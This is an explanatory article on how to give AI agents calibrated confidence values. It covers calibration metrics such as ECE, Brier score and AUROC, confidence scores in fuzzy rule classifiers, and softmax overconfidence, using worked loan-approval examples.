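# Giving an AI agent a calibrated confidence value for each recommendation or action

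## What a confidence value says and what makes it calibrated

A confidence value is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that gives the probability that one output of an AI agent is right. "Agent" here covers any system that recommends decisions or takes actions, from a credit-scoring program to a language model that edits code over many steps. People who supervise agents use the value to choose which outputs to accept and which to check, and other software can use it to trigger a second look or a halt. The value is suitable for these uses only if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the outputs given a value of 0.8 are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the current definition back to Glenn Brier's 1950 score for probabilistic weather forecasts and the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 description of the well-calibrated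 forecaster.

### The target event

Suppose a bank's agent recommends approving a loan and attaches a confidence value of 0.8. A loan officer will probably read this as "80% confident", but it could mean confidence that the applicant will repay in full, that the applicant will get through the first year without missing a payment, or only that an experienced officer would also have approved the loan. These events happen at different rates. If 95% of such applicants get through the first year without missing a payment and 80% repay in full, then 0.8 is accurate for full repayment and much too low for the first year. Nobody can tell from data whether the agent is well calibrated until somebody chooses the event that the value refers to, called the target event.

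The chance of repayment also differs from the chance that the recommendation is right. Suppose a default costs the bank nine times what a repaid loan earns. Approving a loan with an 80% chance of repayment then loses money on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so the agent should refuse it, even though the applicant would probably have repaid. If the agent attaches the value 0.8 to the refusal, a reader could interpret it as an 80% chance of repayment or an 80% chance of default. The bank can't check either interpretation, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It is better for the builder to choose a target event that someone will eventually observe, and to state that event next to the number.

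With language models, the target event also depends on when the agent produces the value. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a value twice, once before it reasons at length and once after. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the value can only estimate how often the model would solve it over many attempts. After reasoning, the value estimates whether the particular answer the model reached is correct. If the model solves a problem in six attempts out of eight, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight attempts, while the target after reasoning is 1 for the six correct answers and 0 for the other two. Training each value against its own target cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems by 52.5%, relative to the best method that produced a single value. Using separate targets helped most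 on questions unlike the training problems.

### Three quantities that people call confidence

Fixing the target event does not remove all the ambiguity, because researchers attach the word "confidence" to different quantities. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, surveyed research on what a human supervisor needs to know, beyond the recommendation itself, in order to accept or reject it. They found the terminology overlapping in places and conflicting in others, and they sorted the information into seven kinds. Three of the seven can easily appear as a percentage beside a recommendation:

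- **The chance that this output is right:** there is an 80% chance that this applicant will repay.
- **Past success on similar cases:** the agent was right about 80% of applicants like this one.
- **Closeness to the training data:** this application is an 80% match to those the agent learned from.

Cancro and colleagues point out that an agent with 99% accuracy in testing may still be facing the one case in a hundred that it gets wrong. Its test accuracy also doesn't show whether the current case resembles the ones in the test.

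Cancro and colleagues illustrate this confusion with two papers that appear to agree. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reported that showing confidence affected people's trust in a model. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, reported that confidence information helped pilots judge when to rely on a system that detects icing in flight. According to Cancro and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used "confidence" to mean historical performance, while McGuirl and Sarter used it to mean closeness to the training data.

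In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They define confidence as the model's predicted probability for the most likely outcome, which is the chance that this particular prediction is right. But participants read a message saying how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar individuals. The survey's label therefore fits the message but not how the value was computed. The rewording did little harm because the experimenters had checked that the model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies. With a miscalibrated model, the message would have misstated how often the model was correct.

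McGuirl and Sarter describe their number in the abstract as the system's confidence in its ability to perform its assigned tasks, which could fit more than one of the three quantities. A 2009 experiment mixed the quantities. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss gave 41 students a simulated aid for finding enemy targets in radar images. They told the students that the aid's confidence reflected how closely the data matched a stored template. But the values were calibrated probabilities, because a target was present in 75%, 50% and 25% of the images that carried those values.

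Closeness to the training data needs a separate number because the other two can be unreliable when an input is far from that data. Cancro and colleagues call high confidence useless when the input probably lies outside the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture happens to contain features that separate the two animals. Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean an input is unfamiliar, since a familiar kind of input can be ambiguous.

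A builder also can't simply use the classifier's internal features to measure how close an input is to the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance (0.537, where chance is 0.5), because the training task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

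An agent can be uncertain because the task itself is uncertain (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), as with unfamiliar inputs. Two loan applicants can submit identical files, and one repays while the other loses a job and defaults. Further study of the files would not have separated them. An agent that has never seen a farmer's accounts, however, lacks knowledge that more data could supply. You can't tell these two kinds of uncertainty apart from a single confidence value. If ten versions of the agent trained on the same records all give a 0.5 chance of repayment, the uncertainty lies in the task. If five give 1 and five give 0, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the versions, which is a sign of missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues state the general rule in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread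 out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions plus a term for their disagreement. The total is one bit in both examples, all from the first term when the versions agree on 0.5 and all from the second when they split.

The distinction matters in practice because an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or for handing the case to someone else. The split is hard to compute for a deployed language model, since there is normally only one trained version and no others to compare its predictions with. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for the many different ideas that machine-learning researchers have put into them.

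Confidence is easy to mix up with uncertainty. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the spread of probability over all possible answers. One diagnostic agent might give 0.5 to influenza and 0.5 to pneumonia, while another gives 0.5 to influenza and 0.1 to each of five other diseases. Both have the same confidence in influenza, but the second agent's uncertainty is about twice as large (2.2 bits of entropy against 1). A measure of spread is useful for ranking cases by difficulty, but it can't be compared directly with a success rate because it isn't a probability of being right.

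### Calibration belongs to groups of outputs

For the chance that this output is right, the formal definition of calibration is short. An agent's values are calibrated if, for every value p that the agent gives,

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{value} = p) = p.$$

A calibrated model can still be wrong often. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a calibrated model with 70% confidence in its answers gets three in ten of them wrong.

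Calibration also doesn't show that a value is right for any one applicant. Suppose 100 applicants receive the value 0.8 and 80 of them repay, so the value is perfectly calibrated. If 50 of them are self-employed and only 30 of those repay, while all 50 salaried applicants do, then 0.8 is too high by 0.2 for a self-employed applicant and too low by 0.2 for a salaried one. Philosophers call the question of which group's rate applies to an individual the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the chance that a woman named Alice will die within the next 12 months. She belongs to many groups with different death rates, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one of those rates.

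Using finer groups does not solve the problem. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, observes that for any imperfect predictor one can define a group that contains only the cases it gets wrong. For example, the 20 applicants who received 0.8 and defaulted form a group with a repayment rate of zero. Only a perfect predictor is therefore calibrated within every group. Hu criticizes the common claim that a score calibrated for each group, such as each racial group, "means the same thing" for every person in those groups. Defenders of this claim assume that race is the right group for judging a given person's score, but they have given no argument for that choice.

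*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is a problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases and one should choose a method calibrated on the sets of interest. Dawid, the statistician who described the well-calibrated forecaster, reviewed several accounts of a single person's risk in *On Individual Risk* (2014). He found each at least somewhat unsatisfactory but accepted that one can often make a reasonable, pragmatic choice of group. These positions lead to much the same practice for someone building an agent, who has to name the groups for which the confidence value should hold, give a reason for each, and measure the success rate within them. Lily Hu's argument still limits what the result can mean, because "calibrated for self-employed applicants" remains a statement about self-employed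 applicants in general.

### Discrimination, and three ways to score the values

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without giving anyone useful information. If 60% of its outputs are right and it attaches 0.6 to every one of them, then Pr(right | value = 0.6) = 0.6, but the value doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. The ability to distinguish them is called discrimination. Evaluators usually report three scores, which calibration and discrimination affect in different ways.

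Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the outputs into groups with similar values, takes the gap between the average value and the actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average value}_m\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of outputs and n_m is the number in group m. The result depends partly on how the evaluator groups the outputs.

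The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence value and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Unlike ECE, the expected Brier score is best only when the agent gives its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the agent gives p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest exactly when p = q.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

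Three imaginary agents, each with 6 right outputs out of 10, show how the scores behave. (Ten outputs are far too few for a real test, but they keep the arithmetic visible.)

| Agent | Values given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 five times (3 right), 0.6 five times (3 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 ten times (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 five times (4 right), 0.4 five times (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

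Agent A is overconfident in half of its outputs. At a confidence of 0.9 its accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.3. At 0.6 there is no gap, so the average gap is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right output at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 0.6 they add 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 2.85, or 0.285 per output. For AUROC, 6 right and 4 wrong outputs make 24 pairs. The right output has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5, which means the two confidence levels do not help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

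Agent B has no gap anywhere, so its ECE is 0. All 24 of its pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Agent C also has an ECE of 0, but its right outputs tend to have higher values than its wrong ones. It has 12 pairs in the right order, 10 ties and 2 in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 17 / 24 ≈ 0.71. Someone with time to check five of C's outputs could choose the five with a value of 0.4 and would find three of its four errors. With B, they would have to pick five at random and would find two errors on average.

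The Brier score does distinguish the three agents, and a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows why. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. With 6 right out of 10, the constant is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Agent A has a penalty of 0.045 and no credit, B has neither, and C has a credit of 0.04. AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it measures how well the values rank cases and ignores calibration. If all of C's values were divided by ten, to 0.08 and 0.04, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 but its ECE would rise to 0.54.

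Finlay and colleagues warn against reading ECE on its own, since a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence can look well calibrated. In some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI system behaved much like agent B, giving similar confidence values to its right and wrong predictions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for obtaining confidence values, found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers. Builders should expect this trade-off between calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a constant confidence value is its extreme case.

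A confidence value can discriminate well merely by tracking question difficulty. Some questions are easy for almost any model, so such a value will rank right answers above wrong ones without reflecting what this particular model knows. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested for this by comparing versions of the same language model saved at different points in its training. On a set of quiz questions, using the probability of the model's own answer as its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.886, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the versions under test. On only the questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong, where difficulty cannot explain the change, the AUROC fell to 0.760 for the answer probability and 0.825 for the trained estimator. The answer probability therefore still reflected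 some of the model's knowledge, but less than its overall score suggested.

Developers of large language models rarely publish any of these scores. Hu and colleagues found no calibration metric in the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4's report was the last to include calibration curves. Anyone who builds an agent on one of these later models therefore has to record the outcomes and compute the scores independently. Good scores on an agent's individual steps also do not guarantee a calibrated confidence value for a whole multi-step task.

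## Confidence from fuzzy if-then rules

Some agents make recommendations using rules written in ordinary words, such as "if income is high and the applicant owns a home, then good customer". Words like "high" have no exact boundary, so fuzzy logic uses numbers between 0 and 1 to specify how well an applicant fits such a rule. The program then uses these numbers to calculate a score for the recommendation. This score is easy to mistake for a calibrated confidence value.

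### Fuzzy sets and the case for readable rules

If a bank counts only incomes above $100,000 as high, it treats $100,001 as high and $99,999 as low, though no loan officer would see a real difference between them. A fuzzy set avoids this jump by giving each income a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The computer scientist Hani Hagras promoted this approach in *Toward Human-Understandable, Explainable AI* (2018). In his manuscript of the article, titled *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, an income of $150,000 is "Low" to degree 0.3 and "High" to degree 0.7. Hagras explains these degrees to mean that if you asked ten people, seven would call $150,000 high and three would call it low.

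In these sets, which researchers call type-1, each income has one exact degree. But experts at three banks would probably draw the boundary of "Low" in three different places. A type-2 fuzzy set includes all their answers, so the degree becomes a range. An income of $150,000, for example, is "Low" to a degree between 0.3 and 0.5. In Hagras's example, the experts all agree that incomes below $80,000 are low and incomes above $180,000 are not, and they disagree only about those in between.

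Hagras argues for fuzzy rules because people can understand them. A loan officer can't read a neural network, and a large decision tree isn't much easier. But the officer can read a short rule about income and time at an address, object to it, or add a rule for a situation missing from the bank's data. Hagras also objects to explaining a decision by a single rule, because people weigh reasons for and against. A very large set of very long rules would be as opaque as a neural network, but Hagras cites methods that keep each rule to three to six conditions even when the data have thousands of inputs.

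Hagras's paper does not define a confidence output. Researchers who want one take it from the calculation that selects the winning rule.

### From membership degrees to a winning rule

A fuzzy classifier usually has several rules, and more than one can apply to the same applicant. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Reliable Classification with Conformal Learning and Interval-Type 2 Fuzzy Sets*, choose among them as follows:

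1. Find the membership degree for each condition in the rule.
2. Multiply these degrees to get the rule's firing strength, $w_r(x)$, which measures how well applicant $x$ fits rule $r$.
3. Compute the rule's support, its average firing strength on past cases that really belonged to the rule's class.
4. Compute the rule's confidence, its share of the total firing strength of all rules on those same cases.
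5. Multiply support by confidence to get the dominance score.
6. Multiply the firing strength by the dominance score to get the association degree.
7. Recommend the class of the rule with the highest association degree.

Steps 3 to 5 need labelled past cases, and the builder carries them out once. The agent repeats the other steps for every new applicant. If the rule's class is $C$ and $n_C$ past cases belong to it, the two measures are

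$$\text{support}_r = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} w_r(x)}{n_C}, \qquad \text{confidence}_r = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} w_r(x)}{\sum_{x \in C} \sum_{r'} w_{r'}(x)}.$$

Suppose a bank has records of 100 applicants who repaid and 100 who defaulted, and its agent has two rules. The Good rule is "if income is High and time at address is Long, then Good". The Bad rule is "if income is Low and debt is High, then Bad". The bank adds up each rule's firing strengths over the records (all figures here are invented):

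| Rule | Total on 100 who repaid | Total on 100 who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 45 |
| Bad | 12 | 90 |

The Good rule has a support of 60/100 = 0.6 and a confidence of 60/(60 + 12) = 0.83, so its dominance is 0.5. The Bad rule has a support of 90/100 = 0.9 and a confidence of 90/(90 + 45) = 0.67, so its dominance is 0.6.

A new applicant earns $150,000. Their time at the address is "Long" and their debt is "High", each to degree 0.8. The Good rule fires at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and multiplying by its dominance of 0.5 gives an association degree of 0.28. The Bad rule fires at 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and multiplying by its dominance of 0.6 gives 0.144. The agent recommends the loan because the Good rule has the higher association degree.

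With type-2 sets, the applicant's income has a range of degrees for each word, from 0.3 to 0.5 for "Low" and from, say, 0.5 to 0.7 for "High". If the other degrees stay at 0.8, the association degree for Good runs from 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 to 0.28, and the one for Bad from 0.144 to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. These ranges overlap between 0.20 and 0.24. If an expert put the income at 0.5 for both words, the recommendation would change to Bad, with 0.24 against 0.20 for Good. *Applying Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Rule Based Classifiers Through a Cluster-Based Class Representation* (Navarro, Wagner and Aickelin, 2016) settles such cases by comparing the midpoints of the ranges. Here the midpoints are 0.24 for Good and 0.192 for Bad, so Good still wins, but anyone who sees only the winner won't know that the ranges overlapped.

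An overlap is a useful warning that the recommendation depends on what people mean by "low", but it is not a statistical margin of error. The width of the range may come from chosen settings rather than from experts. Navarro and colleagues produce the range by running the same membership formula with two parameter values, 1.5 and 2.5, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez cap the lower end of each degree at 0.8. Other settings would give wider or narrower ranges for the same applicant.

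### Two formulas for a rule's confidence

The formula for confidence in the 2025 paper differs from the one in older work. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto (2005), in *Rule Weight Specification in Fuzzy Rule-Based Classification Systems*, give the standard version, which comes from data mining:

$$\text{confidence}_r = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} w_r(x)}{\sum_{\text{all } x} w_r(x)}$$

This is the share of a rule's firing that falls on cases of the class it predicts. The denominator includes cases where the rule fired and was wrong. In the 2025 formula, both sums cover only cases of the rule's class, so firing on applicants from other classes doesn't lower its confidence. Its confidence falls only when other rules fire on applicants of its class.

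The bank's Good rule fires nearly as strongly on people who defaulted (45) as on people who repaid (60), so its standard confidence is only 60/105 = 0.57, while the 2025 formula gives 0.83. For the Bad rule, the standard confidence is higher, at 90/102 = 0.88, compared with 0.67 from the 2025 formula. Someone who reads "confidence 0.83" as "right 83% of the time when it applies" would badly overestimate how often the Good rule is right.

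The definition of support also varies. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto divide by the total number of cases, while Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez divide by the number of cases in the rule's class. The formula printed in *ARTxAI* (Fumanal-Idocin, Andreu-Perez, Hagras and colleagues, 2023), a paper on classifying paintings, divides by the number of rules.

Other papers use the standard ratio for confidence. Navarro and colleagues use it with the midpoint of each type-2 range. Jain and Abraham, in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzy Classification Methods on Breast Cancer Data*, start from the same sums but subtract the average for the competing classes, so a rule that fires equally on every class gets a grade of zero. The same word can stand for any of these quantities, so the code is worth checking as well as the paper.

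Even the standard ratio depends on which class counts as right. *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis, 2026) uses a neural network to detect wear in a ship's engines, then fits fuzzy rules to the network's predictions around each case to explain them. Its formula treats the class the network predicted as the right one, so a rule confidence of 0.9 means that the rule matches the network about 90% of the time in that neighborhood, and the network itself may be wrong. The network's AUROC of 0.99 measures how well it separates worn engines from healthy ones and doesn't show how well its right outputs can be told apart from its wrong ones.

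### Why the score is not a probability of being right

The membership degree of 0.7 describes how people use the word "high". The bank knows that the applicant earns $150,000, and the degree would stay at 0.7 whether 95% of applicants with that income repay or only 40% do. If all ten people in Hagras's poll called the income high, the degree would rise to 1 without making repayment any more certain. Wagner and Hagras, in *Employing zSlices Based General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets to Model Multi Level Agreement*, explicitly use type-2 sets to represent levels of agreement, and agreement is a better description of what a membership degree measures.

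Multiplying the degrees moves firing strength further from a success rate. If an applicant meets each of a rule's three conditions to degree 0.9, the rule's firing strength is 0.73. With six such conditions it is 0.53, although the applicant fits each condition equally well and the longer rule may be more accurate. Navarro and colleagues note that classifiers commonly take the smallest degree instead of the product, which would give 0.9 in both cases. Both are reasonable measures of fit. Of the three quantities that people call confidence, firing strength is nearest to closeness, since it measures how well a case matches a description.

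It is much more reasonable to interpret standard rule confidence as a probability. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto describe it as a numerical approximation of the conditional probability of the class, given the rule's conditions. But the classifier multiplies it by firing strength, and they acknowledge that this product is hard to interpret because it combines "a linguistic compatibility and a probabilistic validity".

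They do mention that the product makes sense in some classifiers with exactly one rule per class. In these, the rule weight is the overall frequency of the class, and the membership function describes how the inputs are distributed within that class, so multiplying the two and dividing by the total is Bayes' rule. The bank's agent also has one rule per class, but its membership functions describe the meaning of "high" and "low" and its weights are dominance scores, so this justification doesn't apply.

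Builders may be tempted to fix the problem by normalizing, that is, dividing each score by the sum of the scores. For the applicant above, 0.28/(0.28 + 0.144) = 0.66, which looks like a 66% chance that Good is right. But the result depends heavily on the choice of rule weight. Here is the same applicant, with the same 200 past records, under four weights:

| Rule weight | Score for Good | Score for Bad | Winner after normalizing |
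|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, 2025 formulas | 0.280 | 0.144 | Good, 66% |
| Dominance, standard support and confidence | 0.096 | 0.095 | Good, 50% |
| Standard confidence alone | 0.320 | 0.212 | Good, 60% |
| Standard confidence minus that of the other class | 0.080 | 0.184 | Bad, 70% |

Each of the four rows adds up to 100%, but at most one can contain the actual repayment rate among applicants like this one. The arithmetic can't show which one does, if any, because none of the weights comes from comparing the agent's past recommendations with their outcomes.

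Builders may also choose a weight that is far from a probability because it can make classification more accurate. Ishibuchi and Yamamoto show this with cases spread evenly along a line from −2 to 2. Cases up to 0.05 belong to Class 1 and the rest to Class 2. Five overlapping triangular fuzzy sets, centered on the whole numbers, supply one rule each. The set centered on 0 straddles the boundary, so its rule for Class 1 has a confidence of only 0.549, while the rule for Class 2 from the set centered on 1 has 0.999. With these confidences as weights, the winning rule switches from Class 1 to Class 2 at 0.355, far from the true boundary. Subtracting the other class's confidence reduces the weights to 0.098 and 0.998 and moves the switch to 0.089. The first rule then has a weight of about 0.1, even though its class is right 55% of the time. In a two-dimensional version of the problem, the subtraction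 raised accuracy from 94.59% to 98.97%.

A weighted vote comes closer to a probability. Each rule votes for every class in proportion to its standard confidence for that class, multiplied by its firing strength. In the example on the line, the membership degrees at any point add up to 1, so the votes do too, without normalizing. This method also reached 99.42% accuracy in two dimensions. But the votes are not calibrated. A case at exactly 0 gets a vote of 0.549 for Class 1, although every case there belongs to Class 1. Across the rest of the line, every recommendation with a winning vote above about 0.52 is right. An agent that reported these votes as confidence values would be severely underconfident. The example has no randomness, so real data would give a different error, but it shows that votes can add up to 1 without matching success rates.

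Ex-Fuzzy, the software library whose inference scheme Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use, has functions for dominance scores and association degrees, and one named "predict_proba". Programmers expect a function with that name to return class probabilities, but they should treat its output as a raw score until they have compared it with outcomes.

### What a reader can check

The defense of these scores is that anyone can see where they came from. A loan officer who doubts the 0.28 can trace it to a 0.7 for income, a 0.8 for time at the address and a dominance of 0.5 for one named rule. The officer can then dispute any of them, perhaps by arguing that $150,000 isn't a high income in that city or that time at an address is a poor reason to lend. A neural network that gives the same applicant a probability of 0.66 may be better calibrated, but the officer can't trace its number to separate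 values and rules in this way.

In *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026), the researchers exported the degrees of 14 predicted defect codes and the activation and support of all 19 rules for each of 326 test cases. They then recomputed the class scores from the rule supports as a check. In one case, a defect code with a degree of 0.78 activated a single-condition rule, and the score for severity class 5 was 0.48. An inspector who disagrees with the rating can check the footage for that defect.

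But the degree came from a model that predicts defect codes, so the readable part of the trace begins only after that prediction. People can use a trace to check that the agent applied its rules correctly and to help find the rule responsible for a mistake, but they can't use it to work out how often recommendations with a score of 0.48 are right.

Choosing a single winning rule also discards part of what Hagras wanted. The loan officer sees the Good rule and its 0.28, but not the reason against the loan, which is low income with high debt. A weighted vote keeps both. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez prefer the winning rule because a decision that depends on several patterns at once is harder to interpret. A builder could decide by the winning rule and still show the strongest opposing rule next to it, which would take little extra work and reveal close calls.

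### How the scores compare with actual results

Studies that measure the ECE or Brier score of a fuzzy classifier's association degrees are hard to find. Researchers usually test accuracy, or how well the rules explain a decision. In *ARTxAI*, however, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues observe that neural networks tend to be overconfident about who painted a picture, and present a fuzzy classifier as a way to get a more trustworthy estimate of reliability.

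Their own results allow a rough check. They trained seven rules to tell Van Gogh's paintings from Gauguin's and printed the dominance score and the test accuracy of each. The three rules with dominance scores below 0.02 had a test accuracy of zero. For the other four, the scores and accuracies were:

| Dominance score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 89% |
| 0.34 | 77% |
| 0.46 | 93% |

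Dominance separated the useless rules from the useful ones, but among the useful ones it had little to do with accuracy, and its values were all much too low to serve as success rates. The accuracies probably rest on few paintings (8 right out of 9 would give 89%), so their exact order means little. Dominance also includes support, which is low for any rule that seldom applies, so the formula should give such a rule a low score even when it is accurate.

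In *Explainable artificial intelligence based analysis for interpreting infant fNIRS data*, Andreu-Perez, Emberson and colleagues (2021) interpret the dominance score more modestly, as a measure of how informative each pattern is. They used fuzzy rules to tell from a baby's brain activity whether the baby was seeing or hearing something, and they list six rules with dominance scores from 0.581 down to 0.019. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) warn that the usual measures of rule quality can be as misleading as a neural network's raw outputs. They use prediction sets instead, with labelled cases to set how often a set contains the right answer.

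*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), by the same two researchers, uses firing strength differently. When a rule fires at 0.56, 0.56 of its weight is divided among the classes in proportion to how often each occurred in the past cases that fit the rule. The remaining 0.44 goes to "don't know". The agent then combines the weights from all the rules using Dempster's rule, a formula from the theory of evidence. A class's combined weight is called its belief, and its belief plus the remaining "don't know" weight is its plausibility. The agent returns every class whose plausibility is at least as high as the highest belief, but abstains if all the classes qualify.

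For the bank's applicant, the Good rule's past cases are 57% repayments and 43% defaults, and the Bad rule's are 12% repayments and 88% defaults. Combining them gives a belief of 0.29 for Good and 0.35 for Bad, with 0.36 left for "don't know". Good has a plausibility of 0.65, well above the 0.35 belief in Bad, so the agent abstains. That seems sensible for an applicant whose recommendation could be reversed by the choice of rule weight. If the agent has to name one class, the method divides the 0.36 equally, which gives 0.47 for Good and 0.53 for Bad. These numbers also add up to 1, but the equal division is a convention and isn't based on evidence that half of such doubtful applicants repay.

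Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested the method on 30 datasets. Its sets contained the right class 92% of the time, against at most 82% for the other set-producing classifiers. Larger sets would raise that figure, but the method also did slightly better on a score that rewards small sets (0.80 against 0.79 for the next best, or 0.83 against 0.80 with a milder penalty for large sets). These results are better evidence of reliability than accuracy alone, but they don't test calibration. The method has no target rate to compare with the 92%, and a rate for whole sets doesn't show how often a class with a belief of 0.35 is correct.

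## Confidence from class probabilities and from similar past cases

A fuzzy classifier's score was not designed to be a probability, but most other classifiers learn from labelled cases to give a probability for every possible answer. The simplest confidence value is the probability of the most likely answer. If the bank's model gives an applicant 0.8 for "repays" and 0.2 for "defaults", it predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.8. Another method bases confidence on what happened in similar past cases instead of on these probabilities.

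### The probability of the most likely answer

Zhang and colleagues used the first method in their income experiment. They worded the value as "correct N times out of 10" because earlier research found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. To get N, they multiplied the value by ten and rounded the result. With two possible answers, the value could not fall below 0.5, so there were only six possible messages. A value of 0.96 becomes "10 times out of 10", which implies that the model never errs, though a calibrated model would be wrong in one out of 25 such cases.

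Zhang and colleagues print no figures from their calibration check, but a rough check is possible from their set-up. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. If the values in each band average near its midpoint, the overall average confidence is about 75%. The model was right on 75% of these cases. This match is encouraging, but overconfidence in one band could still be offset by underconfidence in another.

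### Softmax probabilities in neural networks

A neural network that classifies cases first computes a score for each answer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for answer $i$. If "repays" scores 1.4 and "defaults" scores 0, the probability of repayment is 4.06/(4.06 + 1) = 0.80. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 even for an untrained network, so, as with normalized fuzzy scores, their sum is no evidence of calibration.

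Any calibration the network has comes from training. The usual penalty for each training case is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. With enough data, this penalty is lowest when the probabilities equal the true frequencies. But a large network can often get every training case right, and it can then reduce the penalty further just by making its scores bigger. Tripling the scores above raises 0.80 to 0.985 without changing the prediction. The network will get some new cases wrong, and it will be overconfident about them.

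Some networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The older networks were overconfident, while the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

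Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a different set of photographs of the same classes. The ECE of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, and that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. Confidence went up relative to accuracy in both groups, but the newer networks had been underconfident, so the shift offset some of that error and lowered their ECE. The ranking changed again on four collections of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. A builder therefore can't tell from a network's ImageNet results or its age whether its confidence values will be too high or too low on the bank's applicants.

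Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 over the known answers, leaving none for "something else". *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows this overconfidence in ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks compute a linear function within each region of possible inputs. If you keep scaling up an input, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the scores grows in proportion to the input. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) states that the softmax probability of one answer then tends to 1, so moving an input far enough from the training data this way makes the network almost certain of its answer.

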